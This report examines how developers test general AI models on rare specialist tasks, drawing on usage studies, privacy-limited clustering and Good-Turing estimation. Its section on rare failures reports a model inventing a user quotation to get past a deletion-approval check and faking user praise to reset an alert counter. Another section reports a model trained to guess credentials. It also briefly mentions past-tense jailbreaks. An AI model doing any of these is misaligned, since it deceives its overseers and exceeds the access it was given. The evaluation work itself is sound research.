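# Testing general AI models for safety on rare tasks they were not trained for

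## What rare tasks are and why ordinary safety testing misses them

A general AI model is offered for open-ended use, and its users choose the tasks. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines general-purpose AI in nearly the same way, as models and systems that can perform a variety of tasks instead of serving one function or domain. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic's launch page for its newest models, lists software migrations, the design of three electronic devices and two solved problems in black-hole physics among the uses during testing alone. Customers add many more, including some that nobody at the company has considered. Safety testing before release covers common requests and well-known dangers much better than uncommon specialist work, even where a mistake in that work could injure someone.

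A session is one conversation with the model, or one run of an agent, which is a model that carries out a job over many steps with tools such as a web browser. Sessions with the same kind of request form a task category, and a rare task is a category that makes up a very small share of sessions. The evaluator chooses how finely to divide the categories, which affects what gets tested. For example, "help with chemistry" may be common enough to get its own tests, but those tests can miss a narrower task within it, such as "how to move a reactive chemical from one container to another". Real usage has a tail, which is all the rare tasks together. A serious failure is an output or action that could cause substantial harm if someone relied on it or it took effect. It counts as a failure even if the user spots the mistake in time.

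### How developers test models before release

Developers mostly test models for safety in three ways. They run benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test inputs with a rule for scoring the outputs. They ask experts to provoke failures by any means they can think of, a practice called red-teaming. They also test for dangerous capabilities, such as skills that would help someone build a biological weapon.

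The results appear in a system card, a document the developer publishes with the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, runs to more than 200 pages. It covers catastrophic risks, cyber attacks, harmful requests, the safety of agents, alignment (whether the model behaves as its makers intend), the model's welfare and its capabilities. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 has nearly the same chapters, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, discusses the November card for the newest models under similar headings. A typical dangerous-capability test in the Opus 5 card consists of two long virology tasks that include planning how to obtain and make a virus. Anthropic treated any score above 0.80 as notable, and the model scored 0.802 and 0.872.

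Most of these tests start from a harm already identified. In both Anthropic cards, for example, chemical risk means chemical weapons. Neither table of contents has a heading for laboratory accidents caused by giving a well-meaning chemist bad advice. The cards report tests of organic chemistry, but present them as measures of skill.

The same habit is common across the wider field. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 170 test only for known risks defined beforehand. Only two looked for unforeseen behaviour. Rauh, Marchal and colleagues (2024), in *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI*, had earlier reviewed more than 200 evaluations and found very few for several kinds of risk. Most examined a model's outputs in isolation from the people using it. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis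 of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports that 34 of 40 agent benchmarks run in a sandbox, a closed-off imitation of the real setting.

Adding more questions to a benchmark does little to test a rare task. A set of 1,000 questions might include one on reactive chemicals. A model that gets it wrong loses a tenth of a percentage point, which nobody looking only at the total will notice. Bengio and colleagues argue that the diversity of uses makes it very difficult to design tests that anticipate every way a model can fail. They cite a study of more than 300,000 real interactions in a medical setting, where models that did well on benchmarks still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers.

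### Three meanings of "not trained for"

When people say a model was "not trained for" a task, they may mean that the training data contain no examples of it, that the developer never deliberately trained the model on it, or that nobody has tested the model's safety on it. A task can fit one of these descriptions without fitting the others.

The hardest condition to establish is that the training data contains no examples of the task, because developers train on immense numbers of documents from across the internet, which could cover almost anything people have written about. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) points out that even questions from prominent benchmarks often leak into training data, either directly or as close paraphrases. The surest way to rule out examples is to use unpublished material, but few evaluators have any for the task they care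 about. For two biology tests of Claude Opus 5, Dyno Therapeutics supplied unpublished genetic sequences, so Anthropic was highly confident that the model had not been exposed to them before.

A lack of deliberate training on a task does not reliably predict how a model will perform on it. Anthropic describes Opus 5 as "not specifically trained for cyber tasks", yet the model outperforms its predecessor on them, probably because it improved in general. Training can also teach bad habits that carry over to tasks where nobody intended to teach anything. A small fraction of Mythos 5.1's computer-use training exercises showed a login screen but provided no valid password, which rewarded guessing. When Anthropic then tried exercises without that flaw, the model attempted to guess credentials every time.

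The third meaning is that no one has tested the model's safety on the task. A model may have seen thousands of laboratory procedures, and its developer may have trained it extensively on chemistry, without anyone checking how often its advice is dangerous. This meaning is the most useful of the three for people who plan tests, because it describes the only gap they can close. The other two mainly help predict how well the model will do.

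Outsiders can rarely tell which meaning applies. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on how much they disclose. The average was about 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier, and training data was among the most opaque topics. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests. The card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes the sources of the training data as a proprietary mix of public web pages, public and private datasets and synthetic data, so a reader can't tell whether it included laboratory procedures. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that developers have some legitimate reasons to withhold information, including intellectual property and the security of the model. Developers often keep internal test results private too, so when no result is published, readers can't tell whether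 the test was never run or the developer kept the result to itself.

### Rare tasks, rare failures and attacks

The word "rare" causes confusion of its own, since a serious failure can be rare for quite different reasons.

A chemist might ask a model how to transfer a liquid that catches fire in air. Hardly anyone asks this, so it is a rare task, but when someone does, the model may fail fairly often, perhaps one time in fifty. Testers can measure that rate without millions of cases, but they have to know that the task exists, collect or write cases of it, and find a grader (the person or model that decides whether an output is a failure) who understands the work.

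A rare failure on a common task is nearly the opposite case. While monitoring its internal traffic, Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 had once responded to a check requiring the user's explicit approval for a deletion by inventing a quotation from the user. Workarounds of this kind appeared in fewer than 0.01% of completions (single responses from the model). In another case, the model was counting consecutive alerts that no human had answered, and it reset the count after inventing a message of praise from a user. This was one of a group of erratic behaviours found in fewer than 0.001% of completions. Ordinary work supplies plenty of sessions in which to look for such failures, so the difficulty is examining enough of them efficiently. If one session in 100,000 contains a real failure and an automatic grader wrongly flags one in 1,000, the grader will raise about a hundred false alarms for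 each real failure. Some failures are also too rare for testing before release to be informative. Anthropic concedes that for some behaviours "no feasible number of investigations could characterize them well".

Hostile users are different because they choose their inputs. Bengio and colleagues give the example of harmful requests that get past a model's safety training when the user puts them in the past tense. It hardly matters how often that wording occurs in ordinary traffic, because attackers search for a wording that works and then reuse it or pass it on. A failure rate of one prompt in a million is therefore not very reassuring if a competent person can find that prompt in an afternoon. The relevant measure is how much skill and time capable attackers need, which testers find out by hiring people to attack the model.

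These cases can overlap. Safeguards sometimes fail when a prompt is in a language that is uncommon in the training data. An attacker can exploit this weakness, and an honest speaker of the language may run into it by accident. Still, a good result on one of the three problems is poor evidence about the others. For example, months of red-teaming against weapons requests don't test how the model answers the chemist's question.

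### A worked deployment

The following deployment and its rates are invented. A general model handles 10 million sessions a month, which its evaluators divide into three strata, or groups that they sample separately. They weight each failure by the harm it could do, so one failure on a high-stakes rare task counts as much as 1,000 failures on common tasks.

| Stratum | Share of sessions | Sessions a month | Serious failure rate | Failures a month | Harm weight | Weighted harm a month |
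|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common tasks | 95% | 9,500,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 95 | 1 | 95 |
| Specialised tasks | 4.9% | 490,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 490 | 10 | 4,900 |
| High-stakes rare tasks | 0.1% | 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 100 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| All sessions | 100% | 10,000,000 | about 1 in 14,600 | 685 | | 104,995 |

One session in a thousand accounts for about 95% of the expected harm. This result depends on weights that are a matter of judgement, but the high-stakes stratum remains the largest source of harm as long as its weight is above 49. Many existing tests could not detect this pattern. Yu and colleagues found that only 36 of their 210 benchmarks distinguish between levels of severity, so on most of the others a failure of weight 1 and a failure of weight 1,000 look alike.

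"Coverage" can mean the share of task categories, of sessions or of expected harm for which relevant test results exist. A developer who tested only the common tasks in the table's deployment could truthfully report coverage of 95% of sessions, even though those tests would cover only about 0.1% of expected harm.

The chemist's task, advising on how to move reactive chemicals in a laboratory, belongs to the high-stakes stratum. It comes up once in 100,000 sessions, or 100 times a month, and the model fails at it one time in 50, so there are about two serious failures a month. With the weight of 1,000, those two failures account for about 20 times as much expected harm as all the failures on common tasks combined.

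The numbers in this example are invented, but researchers do use models this way. *LabSafety Bench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of graduate researchers at the University of Notre Dame in which more than 10% regularly used language models for experimental design and details, and more than 30% placed at least moderate trust in the suggestions. The benchmark includes 404 realistic laboratory scenarios, and none of the models tested on hazard identification scored above 70%. One of them, GPT-4o, answered up to 86.55% of the text-only multiple-choice questions correctly, so a model that does well on such questions can still miss hazards in a described scene. Those models are now several generations old. The scores also measure how completely a model lists hazards, not how often it gives dangerous advice, so they aren't evidence for or against the invented rate of one in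 50. The heavy weight in the example is consistent with *LABSHIELD* (2026), a newer benchmark that describes laboratory hazards as frequent and often hard to see, with consequences that are typically irreversible.

Now suppose that an evaluator draws 100,000 sessions at random from the month's traffic and grades every one correctly. That is a large sample, and it will probably contain about seven serious failures: one on a common task, five on specialised tasks and one somewhere in the high-stakes stratum. It gives a rough idea of the overall failure rate. Of the reactive-chemicals task, however, it will contain one session on average, and there is a 37% chance that it contains none. A randomly chosen session has a 1 in 100,000 chance of belonging to the task and then a 1 in 50 chance of failing, which comes to 1 in 5 million. The chance that the sample includes at least one such failure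 is therefore

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{5{,}000{,}000}\right)^{100{,}000} \approx 0.02$$

So the evaluator has roughly a 2% chance of seeing at least one failure on a task that goes seriously wrong about twice a month. If the evaluator graded just 100 sessions of that task, the chance would be about 87%.

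## What usage studies show about rare tasks

An evaluator testing rare tasks first has to know what people ask for. The best record is developers' logs of user sessions, and several companies have published studies of those logs since late 2024. The studies show that a few kinds of request make up much of the traffic and thousands of others make up the rest. They reveal much less about any particular rare task, partly because privacy protections remove small groups of conversations.

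### How developers study usage without reading conversations

Developers handle too many conversations for people to read, and reading them would expose users' private affairs to staff. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the system Anthropic built to analyze conversations without having staff read them, since renamed Anthropic Insights. A model reads each conversation in a sample and answers set questions about it, such as what task the user wants done, leaving out private details. The system converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for answers with similar meanings. The k-means algorithm then uses the embeddings to group the answers into clusters. The system deletes any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts, and a model writes a title and summary for each remaining cluster. A model then checks the summaries and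 removes any that still contain private information. Analysts see thousands of short descriptions with counts, arranged from broad to narrow.

Clio costs about $49 to run on 100,000 conversations. To check its accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial chats whose topics they knew. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. That test scored broad categories, so it is weak evidence that Clio would distinguish a narrow task, such as the chemist's question about moving reactive chemicals, from chemistry help in general.

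Clio deletes small clusters because an unusual request can identify the person who made it. Tamkin and colleagues count information as private even if it points only to a small group, such as a village of 100 people or a business of 15. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from summaries like Clio's, gives a cluster of fewer than 50 chats as an example of one that Clio would remove. Some of Anthropic's published studies set a much higher minimum.

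### How much usage lies in the tail

Anthropic uses this method for the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on what people do with Claude. For the September 2025 edition, it sampled 1 million conversations from Claude.ai, its chat service, and 1 million records from its API, which businesses and programmers use to build Claude into their own software. A model matched each conversation or record to a task in O*NET, a US catalogue of the tasks in each occupation.

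Usage was very uneven across tasks. The least-used 80% of task categories accounted for 12.7% of Claude.ai use and 10.5% of API use. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every task has an equal share and 1 when a single task has all the usage, was 0.84 for Claude.ai and 0.86 for the API.

These figures give a rough idea of how rare a typical rare task is. In *Economic primitives*, Anthropic (2026) counted more than 3,000 different work tasks on Claude.ai in November 2025. If the August list was about as long, the bottom 80% contained about 2,400 tasks, each averaging about 0.005% of conversations, or 1 in 19,000. The chemist's task in the worked deployment, at 1 session in 100,000, is about five times rarer, which would not be unusual in such an uneven distribution.

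A task can be rare for different reasons, and the reason affects how long it stays rare. Anthropic's September 2025 report points out that debugging software simply happens far more often than negotiating circus contracts. Other tasks may be rare because the model can't manage the reasoning they require or because they need a regulatory approval that doesn't exist yet. Once such an obstacle is removed, usage can rise quickly. Internet and library research grew from 0.003% of Claude.ai conversations in early 2025 to 0.27% that August, after Anthropic launched a research feature in April. An evaluator who skipped this task in March because it was rare would have missed a use that was about 90 times as common five months later.

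*Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the top ten tasks on Claude.ai grew from 21% of conversations in January 2025 to 24% in November, then fell to 19% in February 2026. The share fell partly because use spread to other tasks, as new users brought more personal questions about things like sports and home maintenance. But programmers were also moving their work from the chat service to the API, where the share of the top ten tasks rose from 28% in August 2025 to 33% in February 2026. Students in some countries were also on winter break, which helps explain why coursework dropped from 19% to 12% of conversations. The fall on Claude.ai is therefore poor evidence that people are bringing more unusual work to AI models overall.

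Almost every task in the February sample had already appeared in an earlier one. This is weak evidence that the index now covers nearly everything people do with Claude, because the labelling model must choose each task from O*NET, which is a fixed list. New kinds of request could be given old labels for years.

### What agents do

Agents need separate study because they can act on a mistake before anyone has read their output. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled 998,481 tool calls from the company's public API. A tool call is a single action by an agent, such as running code or sending a message. Claude scored each call for risk, from 1 (an error would have no consequences) to 10 (an error could cause substantial harm). It also scored autonomy from 1 to 10, with low scores for agents that seemed to be following explicit instructions and high scores for agents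 working independently. The researchers then grouped similar calls and averaged the scores within each group.

Most calls were low-risk, and nearly half were for software engineering. Claude classified 0.8% of the actions, or about 8,000 calls in the sample, as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. It detected at least one apparent safeguard for 80% of calls and some human involvement in 73%. Anthropic treats its figures for human oversight as upper limits because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none.

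One of the higher-risk groups closely resembles the chemist's task. It is described as "Relocate metallic sodium and reactive chemical containers in laboratory settings" and averaged 4.8 for risk and 2.9 for autonomy. Sodium reacts violently with water, so a mistake could injure someone. Small groups were removed, so this one must have included more than a handful of calls and customers. For comparison, retrieving patients' medical records scored 4.4 for risk, and putting bug fixes into live web applications scored 3.6. The scores are useful mainly for such comparisons, since Anthropic left Claude to judge what each number meant.

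Nobody outside the customers concerned knows whether the calls moved any real sodium. Anthropic can't tell real actions from simulated ones, and it expects that many of the riskiest groups are evaluations. The riskiest group in its published table, with a score of 6.0, consisted of building hidden ways to steal access keys, which is the sort of task a security test would contain. The sodium calls might have come from a laboratory robot, inventory software or a safety benchmark. Researchers have built several safety benchmarks about laboratories, including LABSHIELD. The sodium group is a reasonable basis for writing tests of the task, but it is much weaker evidence of how often people do it.

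The 0.8% figure also depends on what the study counts. In 2026 Anthropic let three outside research groups design their own studies, each covering roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May. One of them, the Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford, found that in over half of the Claude conversations it studied, people delegated consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. This is consistent with the agent study because an agent might read 200 files and then send one email that it can't take back. Only one of those 201 calls is irreversible, but the session still has an irreversible result. The session is usually the better unit for planning tests, but Anthropic can't reliably link separate API requests into sessions.

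### Small shares of very large numbers

Other companies' studies differ considerably on which uses are rare. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) studied more than 100 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) handled by OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to hundreds of models, and found that creative roleplay and coding made up an outsized share of use. OpenAI's *How People Use ChatGPT* (September 2025) found that practical guidance, information seeking and writing made up nearly 80% of conversations. Programming accounted for only 4.2% of messages, and games and roleplay for 0.4%.

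Part of the gap comes from the users, because OpenRouter serves many developers while OpenAI studied consumer accounts. Part of it comes from the unit of measurement, because a roleplay session with 50,000 tokens adds as much to a token count as 100 questions with 500 tokens each. Roleplay looks like a minor use on one service and a leading use on another, so an evaluator can't apply the list of rare tasks from one company's report to another company's model.

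The OpenRouter study is particularly unhelpful about rare tasks. Its task labels are based on about 0.25% of prompts and responses, and the labelling program reads at most the first 1,000 characters of a prompt. Prompts that fit no main category go into a group called "Others", which Aubakirova and colleagues exclude from most of their analyses. That is sensible for a study of the main uses of AI, but it leaves out much of what someone planning tests of rare tasks would want to see.

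Rare types of conversation can still involve many people. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT users active in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had around 800 million weekly users at the time, so these percentages correspond to about 560,000 and 1.2 million people a week.

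The shares of messages were smaller still, at about 0.01% for signs of psychosis or mania and 0.05% for signs of suicidal thinking. An evaluator who ranked subjects by their share of messages would place both near the bottom. OpenAI cautioned that such conversations are so rare that small changes in how it measures them can change the numbers a lot. Even so, the estimates show that a developer can count something that makes up one message in 10,000 if it knows what to look for, as OpenAI did here, but no one is looking for most rare tasks.

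### What the privacy limits remove

Clio was meant to find uses that nobody had anticipated. It can find fairly common ones, but its limits on small groups make it much less suitable for rare tasks. In its September 2025 report, Anthropic left out any table cell, such as one task in one country, with fewer than 15 conversations or 5 accounts. Clusters built from users' requests needed at least 500 conversations and 250 accounts. This means that in a sample of 1 million conversations, a request that makes up less than one conversation in 2,000 normally can't appear as its own cluster.

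A sample of 1 million sessions from the worked deployment would contain about ten of the chemist's sessions, which is below both limits. On average, the evaluator would have to process 1.5 million sessions to reach the lower limit of 15, and 50 million, or five months of the deployment's entire traffic, to reach the higher limit of 500.

Those ten sessions could disappear from the results in two ways. If they formed their own cluster, the system would delete it. They are more likely to end up in a larger cluster, because k-means assigns every conversation to one, and the larger cluster's summary might mention only "chemistry concepts and laboratory techniques". This is harder to notice than a deletion, because a reader can add up the published shares to see how much was deleted, but the shares still add up to 100% when a rare task is absorbed into a common one, and chemistry appears to be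 a large and harmless category.

The limit on accounts hides another kind of rare task, one performed often but by very few customers. If a company used a single account to have an agent adjust the settings of an industrial furnace 10,000 times a month, the group would never appear because all the sessions would come from one customer. Anthropic acknowledges that its agent study doesn't show tasks performed by only a small number of customers. Unusual industrial and scientific uses are likely to begin with one or two specialist firms.

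*Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) describes an audit in which specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the clusters that Anthropic planned to publish. They identified no one, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project by its distinctive wording. In response, Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially in future studies. The higher minimum will protect users better, but it will also leave more rare tasks out of the published data.

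Sampling one field more heavily can recover some of what is lost. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* reports that Anthropic released a study of 207,049 sessions of research work in November 2026. Suppose that research made up 5% of the worked deployment and included all of the chemist's sessions. A sample of 207,049 sessions drawn only from research would then contain about 41 of the chemist's sessions, compared with two in an equally large sample of all traffic. That would clear the limit of 15 conversations but not the limit of 500. The evaluator must also guess in advance which field the rare task belongs to.

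### What the labels hide

Occupational lists such as O*NET stay the same from one report to the next, and economists can connect them to wages and employment, but they are much too coarse a record of what people ask AI models to do to be useful for safety testing. Anthropic notes that a "debugging" label could refer to fixing a small error in one function or to reworking a whole codebase. Similarly, "prepare chemical solutions" would be a reasonable label for both diluting vinegar and making something explosive.

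The labels also describe the request instead of the person making it. In a survey linked to usage data from May and June 2026, Anthropic found that 23% of respondents worked in management, but management tasks accounted for only 4% of sessions, probably because managers mostly use Claude for other things, such as writing and analysis. Task labels also don't show the user's expertise, which matters a great deal for safety. A first-year student may follow a dangerous procedure that an experienced chemist may recognize as dangerous and ignore.

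Anthropic also builds a list of uses from the requests themselves, partly to catch those that standard lists miss. However, the labelling model will answer any question it is given, even when the conversation contains no relevant evidence. In Anthropic's example, Claude is asked about users' attitudes to running, and might conclude from a request for book recommendations that the person prefers sitting down and so dislikes running. Similarly, if a question asks for a problem in every conversation without allowing the answer "none", the results will overstate how often things go wrong. The instructions for naming clusters also encourage Claude to describe harmful behaviour clearly, which sometimes produces names that exaggerate what the conversations contain. An alarming name is therefore a reason to investigate the cluster.

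These mistakes are hard to find because the privacy rules prevent anyone from reading the conversations. The outside researchers in the 2026 pilot tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats, where they could compare the labels with the text. Anthropic reports that some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on real Claude traffic. It withheld all the results of one question from one of the three groups because it strongly suspected that faulty wording had distorted them.

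False alarms can outnumber real cases in a search for rare failures, and they also inflate the counts of rare tasks. Suppose the labelling model correctly labels all ten of the chemist's sessions in the sample of 1 million but gives the same label to one in 10,000 of the others. The study would report about 110 sessions, 11 times the true number. For a task with 100,000 sessions in the sample, the same error rate would change the count by less than 0.1%. Unless someone has checked the label against known examples, a published share of a few thousandths of a percent may be mostly labelling errors.

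### Seasonal work and one-week samples

Until 2026, each edition of the Economic Index sampled seven days of traffic. The three editions before the latest used weeks in August 2025, November 2025 and February 2026. A week is usually enough for common tasks, although the choice of week still matters because some of them vary over the year, as coursework does when it drops over the winter break. Many specialist tasks, however, are done only at a particular time of year.

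In the latest edition, Anthropic replaced the weekly samples with continuous sampling, and the data covered the US tax filing deadline of 15 April 2026. On 14 April, tax-related requests were eight times as common as on an average day in May. They stayed about as high on the 15th and dropped sharply the next day. If the earlier sample weeks resembled May, an evaluator relying on them would have underestimated the peak by a factor of eight. People filing at the peak also have the least time to check an answer.

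Tax advice is common enough to appear in any week's data, but a rarer seasonal task could be missing. For example, farmers may ask about toxic gas in newly filled silos for a few weeks after harvest and hardly at all during the rest of the year. Four one-week samples cover 4 of the year's 52 weeks, so they would have roughly a 1 in 13 chance of including a task concentrated in a single week.

Continuous sampling solves this problem for the developer, which can look at any day. Outsiders gain less because Anthropic releases the underlying data as monthly totals, in which a two-day peak largely disappears. Rare seasonal tasks are also still subject to the limits on small groups.

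### One provider at a time

No public study covers all AI use, or even all use of one company's models. To measure how much the choice of source matters, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) compared conversations from Microsoft's Bing Copilot with WildChat, a collection of chats from people who received free access to GPT models in return for sharing their data. By the end of the periods studied, generating text made up 11.6% of requests to Bing Copilot and 55.3% of those in WildChat. Requests for help reaching a website made up 5.3% of Copilot's traffic at the start, but WildChat users almost never made them. Hicke and Tomlinson conclude that WildChat doesn't represent typical users, and the same caution applies to safety tests that researchers build from it.

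The main studies differ in what they count and in whom they leave out:

| Study | Unit | Period | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude.ai | Conversations | One week in August 2025 | Business plans; conversations flagged as possible violations |
| Anthropic, API | Single exchanges | August 2025 | Customers with about half of API traffic |
| Anthropic, agents | Tool calls | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Actions by only a few customers |
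| Aubakirova and colleagues, task labels | Tokens | May to November 2025 | Users who did not opt in; "Others" in most analyses |
| Hicke and Tomlinson, Bing Copilot | Conversations | April to September 2024 | Users of non-English interfaces; users active before April |

Some of these gaps fall where serious failures are most likely. The September 2025 sample of Claude.ai excluded conversations that Anthropic had flagged as potential violations of its safety rules. This makes sense in a report on the economy, but automatic filters can flag honest work that looks dangerous. They might flag a chemist's question about how to handle a liquid that ignites in air, for example, which would exclude it from the sample before the clustering began.

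Business use is the other large gap. The original Clio study and the 2026 pilot with outside researchers both excluded business plans and API customers. These customers are the most likely to run specialist work at scale, with agents acting on the results. Anthropic's own API studies fill part of the gap, but they cover single exchanges or single tool calls and can't be used to trace a job from beginning to end. An outside evaluator studying a rare industrial use will probably learn more by asking firms in that industry than from any usage study published so far.

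## Listing the tasks and finding which have never been tested

To find untested tasks, an evaluator needs a list of tasks to compare with existing tests. Usage data can't supply the whole list, because a rare task may be missing from the sample or grouped into a larger cluster, and some dangerous tasks haven't come up yet. An evaluator should add tasks from outside lists to those found in usage, estimate how much traffic falls in categories the sample missed, and then check which tasks on the combined list have no test.

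### Building the list from two directions

Half of the work starts with a random sample of sessions, which a model sorts into clusters of similar requests. Privacy limits remove small clusters, but a developer can first have the model compare them with the existing tests, without staff having to read them. For each cluster, the evaluator should record the number of sessions and separate accounts, and whether the model in those sessions only gave advice or also acted.

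The other half starts from lists that people made for other purposes. The largest is the O\*NET catalogue, in which *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) counts 923 occupations and 18,796 task requirements. Its labels are coarse, but it works well as a checklist of jobs an evaluator wouldn't otherwise think of. *Where can AI be used?* (Cai, YeckehZaare and colleagues, 2026) splits up the many entries that combine several activities and arranges the results in a hierarchy of 39,603 activities, typically nine levels deep. For example, "Select banding methods to permit identification of chromosome pairs" appears under the more general activity "Select method".

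Cai and colleagues also sorted 13,275 AI applications into this hierarchy and found 92% of them in 6.8% of the activities. In one group of 222 activities that involve creating information, 123 had no applications. People can still use a general model for those activities without anyone building a product first. Cai and colleagues suggest that if AI can perform a general activity, it can probably perform the more specialised versions too. An evaluator could therefore first examine the activities without applications whose neighbours in the hierarchy already have many.

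O\*NET covers paid work in the United States, so it leaves out most household jobs and hobbies. It also isn't arranged by danger. Lists of hazardous procedures help with both problems. For instance, a laboratory safety manual probably has a section on liquids that ignite in air, which would put the chemist's task on the list even if no sampled session contained it.

Lists of AI hazards are less helpful here because they are broad, and the evaluator still has to work out which ordinary tasks could accidentally lead to each hazard. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) describes two such lists. A draft of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI names four systemic risks: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. AILuminate, a set of safety tests from the industry group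 MLCommons, covers 12 hazards.

Incident reports are more specific. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) describes a collection of agent failures that records how each one happened. Its creators use the records to write test scenarios and find gaps in existing test sets. Such reports are weak evidence of how often something happens. The paper notes that NASA's voluntary aviation reporting system carries a warning that its reports can't be used to estimate total frequency. An incident is therefore a good reason to add a task to the list, but the evaluator has to find the task's share of sessions some other way.

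Some entries should also describe the user. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examined 1,331 publicly reported AI incidents involving children and concluded that tests of the model alone can't anticipate the most commonly documented routes to harm. A question about losing weight, for example, carries different risks when a twelve-year-old asks it, so it may need two entries.

### How finely to cut the categories

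The evaluator must then decide how narrow each category should be, because this choice can greatly change the measured coverage. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which presents OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, compares the benchmark's 220 public tasks with O\*NET at three levels of detail. The tasks cover 25 of 35 skills (71%), 26 of 41 work activities (63%) and 208 of 1,470 occupational tasks (14%). An evaluator could therefore make coverage look higher by reporting only the skills figure.

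Failure rates depend on the choice too. Suppose the chemist's task has 100 sessions and two serious failures a month. It belongs to a "chemistry help" category with 100,000 sessions and no other serious failures. The category's failure rate is then one in 50,000 sessions, which looks a thousand times safer than the task's own rate of one in 50.

A reasonable rule is to put two requests in the same category if a specialist would expect them to go wrong in the same way and with similar consequences. For example, requests about transferring two liquids that ignite in air can share a category if chemists use the same technique for both, but a request about transferring salt water belongs in a different category. Narrow categories take more work because each needs its own test cases and someone qualified to grade them, so it makes sense to use them only where a mistake could injure someone.

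The evaluator should decide on the task categories before checking which ones have tests. Otherwise it is tempting to merge an untested task with a similar one that has been tested, which raises coverage without a new test. Reporting coverage at two levels of detail makes such merging easier to spot.

### Estimating what the sample missed

Even a large sample will miss some tasks. The missing mass is the share of future sessions that will fall in categories absent from the sample. It may seem impossible to estimate, since it concerns things nobody has seen, but there is a simple formula for it:

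$$\text{estimated missing mass} = \frac{n_1}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of sampled sessions and $n_1$ is the number of categories that appear exactly once. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed the method at Bletchley Park in the 1940s, according to *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023). Good published it in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters* (1953) as a way to estimate the chance that the next animal caught will belong to a species not yet caught, and credited Turing with the central formula. Geneticists now use the same idea to decide how many more genomes to sequence.

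Suppose an evaluator samples 100,000 sessions from the example deployment and finds 600 categories that appear exactly once. The estimated missing mass is 600 / 100,000, or 0.6%. At 10 million sessions a month, about 60,000 would belong to categories that the sample missed.

This works because each session in the sample can stand in for a new one. If the evaluator sets one session aside, its category will be missing from the other 99,999 only if that category appeared exactly once in the sample. Doing this for every session in turn would find the category missing 600 times out of 100,000. That fraction, 0.6%, estimates how often a new session will belong to an unseen category.

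The algebra gives the same result. Let $p_i$ be category $i$'s true share of sessions. The chance that the category is absent from all $n$ sampled sessions is $(1-p_i)^n$, and when it is absent it adds $p_i$ to the missing mass. The expected missing mass is therefore

$$E[M_0] = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^n$$

The chance that category $i$ appears exactly once is $n\,p_i(1-p_i)^{n-1}$. Adding this up over all categories and dividing by $n$ gives

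$$\frac{E[n_1]}{n} = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{n-1}$$

The two sums differ only in the exponent. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (Lee and Böhme, 2024) explains that the formula gives an unbiased estimate of the missing mass for a sample with one session fewer. For a sample of this size, the resulting bias is at most about 2 in 100,000, which is negligible compared with 0.6%. The evaluator can also use the formula without knowing how many categories exist.

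Chance affects the estimate somewhat more. Good treats the variance of $n_1$ as roughly equal to $n_1$, which gives a standard deviation of about 24 categories here, so chance would rarely move the estimate by more than about 0.05 percentage points. The method is much less dependable when the count is small. If only three categories appeared once, one more or one fewer would change the estimate by a third.

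*STADS* (2018) applies the formula to software testing and reads the inverse of the missing mass as the number of further cases a tester can expect to need before finding something new. With a missing mass of 0.6%, the evaluator should find a new category after about 167 more sessions, which is a good reason to keep sampling. Tripling the sample to 300,000 sessions would cut the chance of missing the chemist's task from 37% to 5%.

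Good also warned that the observed share of a rare species tends to be too high, because the sample included some rare species by chance and missed others like them. Categories that appear once in 100,000 sessions therefore have, on average, a true share below 1 in 100,000. His correction replaces the count of 1 with $2n_2/n_1$, where $n_2$ is the number of categories that appear twice. If 200 categories appear twice in the example, the corrected count is 0.67. The categories seen once then average 1 session in 150,000, or about 67 sessions a month instead of 100.

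### What can make the estimate wrong

The formula assumes that the sessions are independent draws from the traffic. Choosing 20,000 accounts and taking five sessions from each would break this assumption. Someone with an unusual job may ask about it in all five, so the category appears five times and doesn't count towards $n_1$. The estimate will then be too low. Drawing each session separately at random from the whole month avoids the problem.

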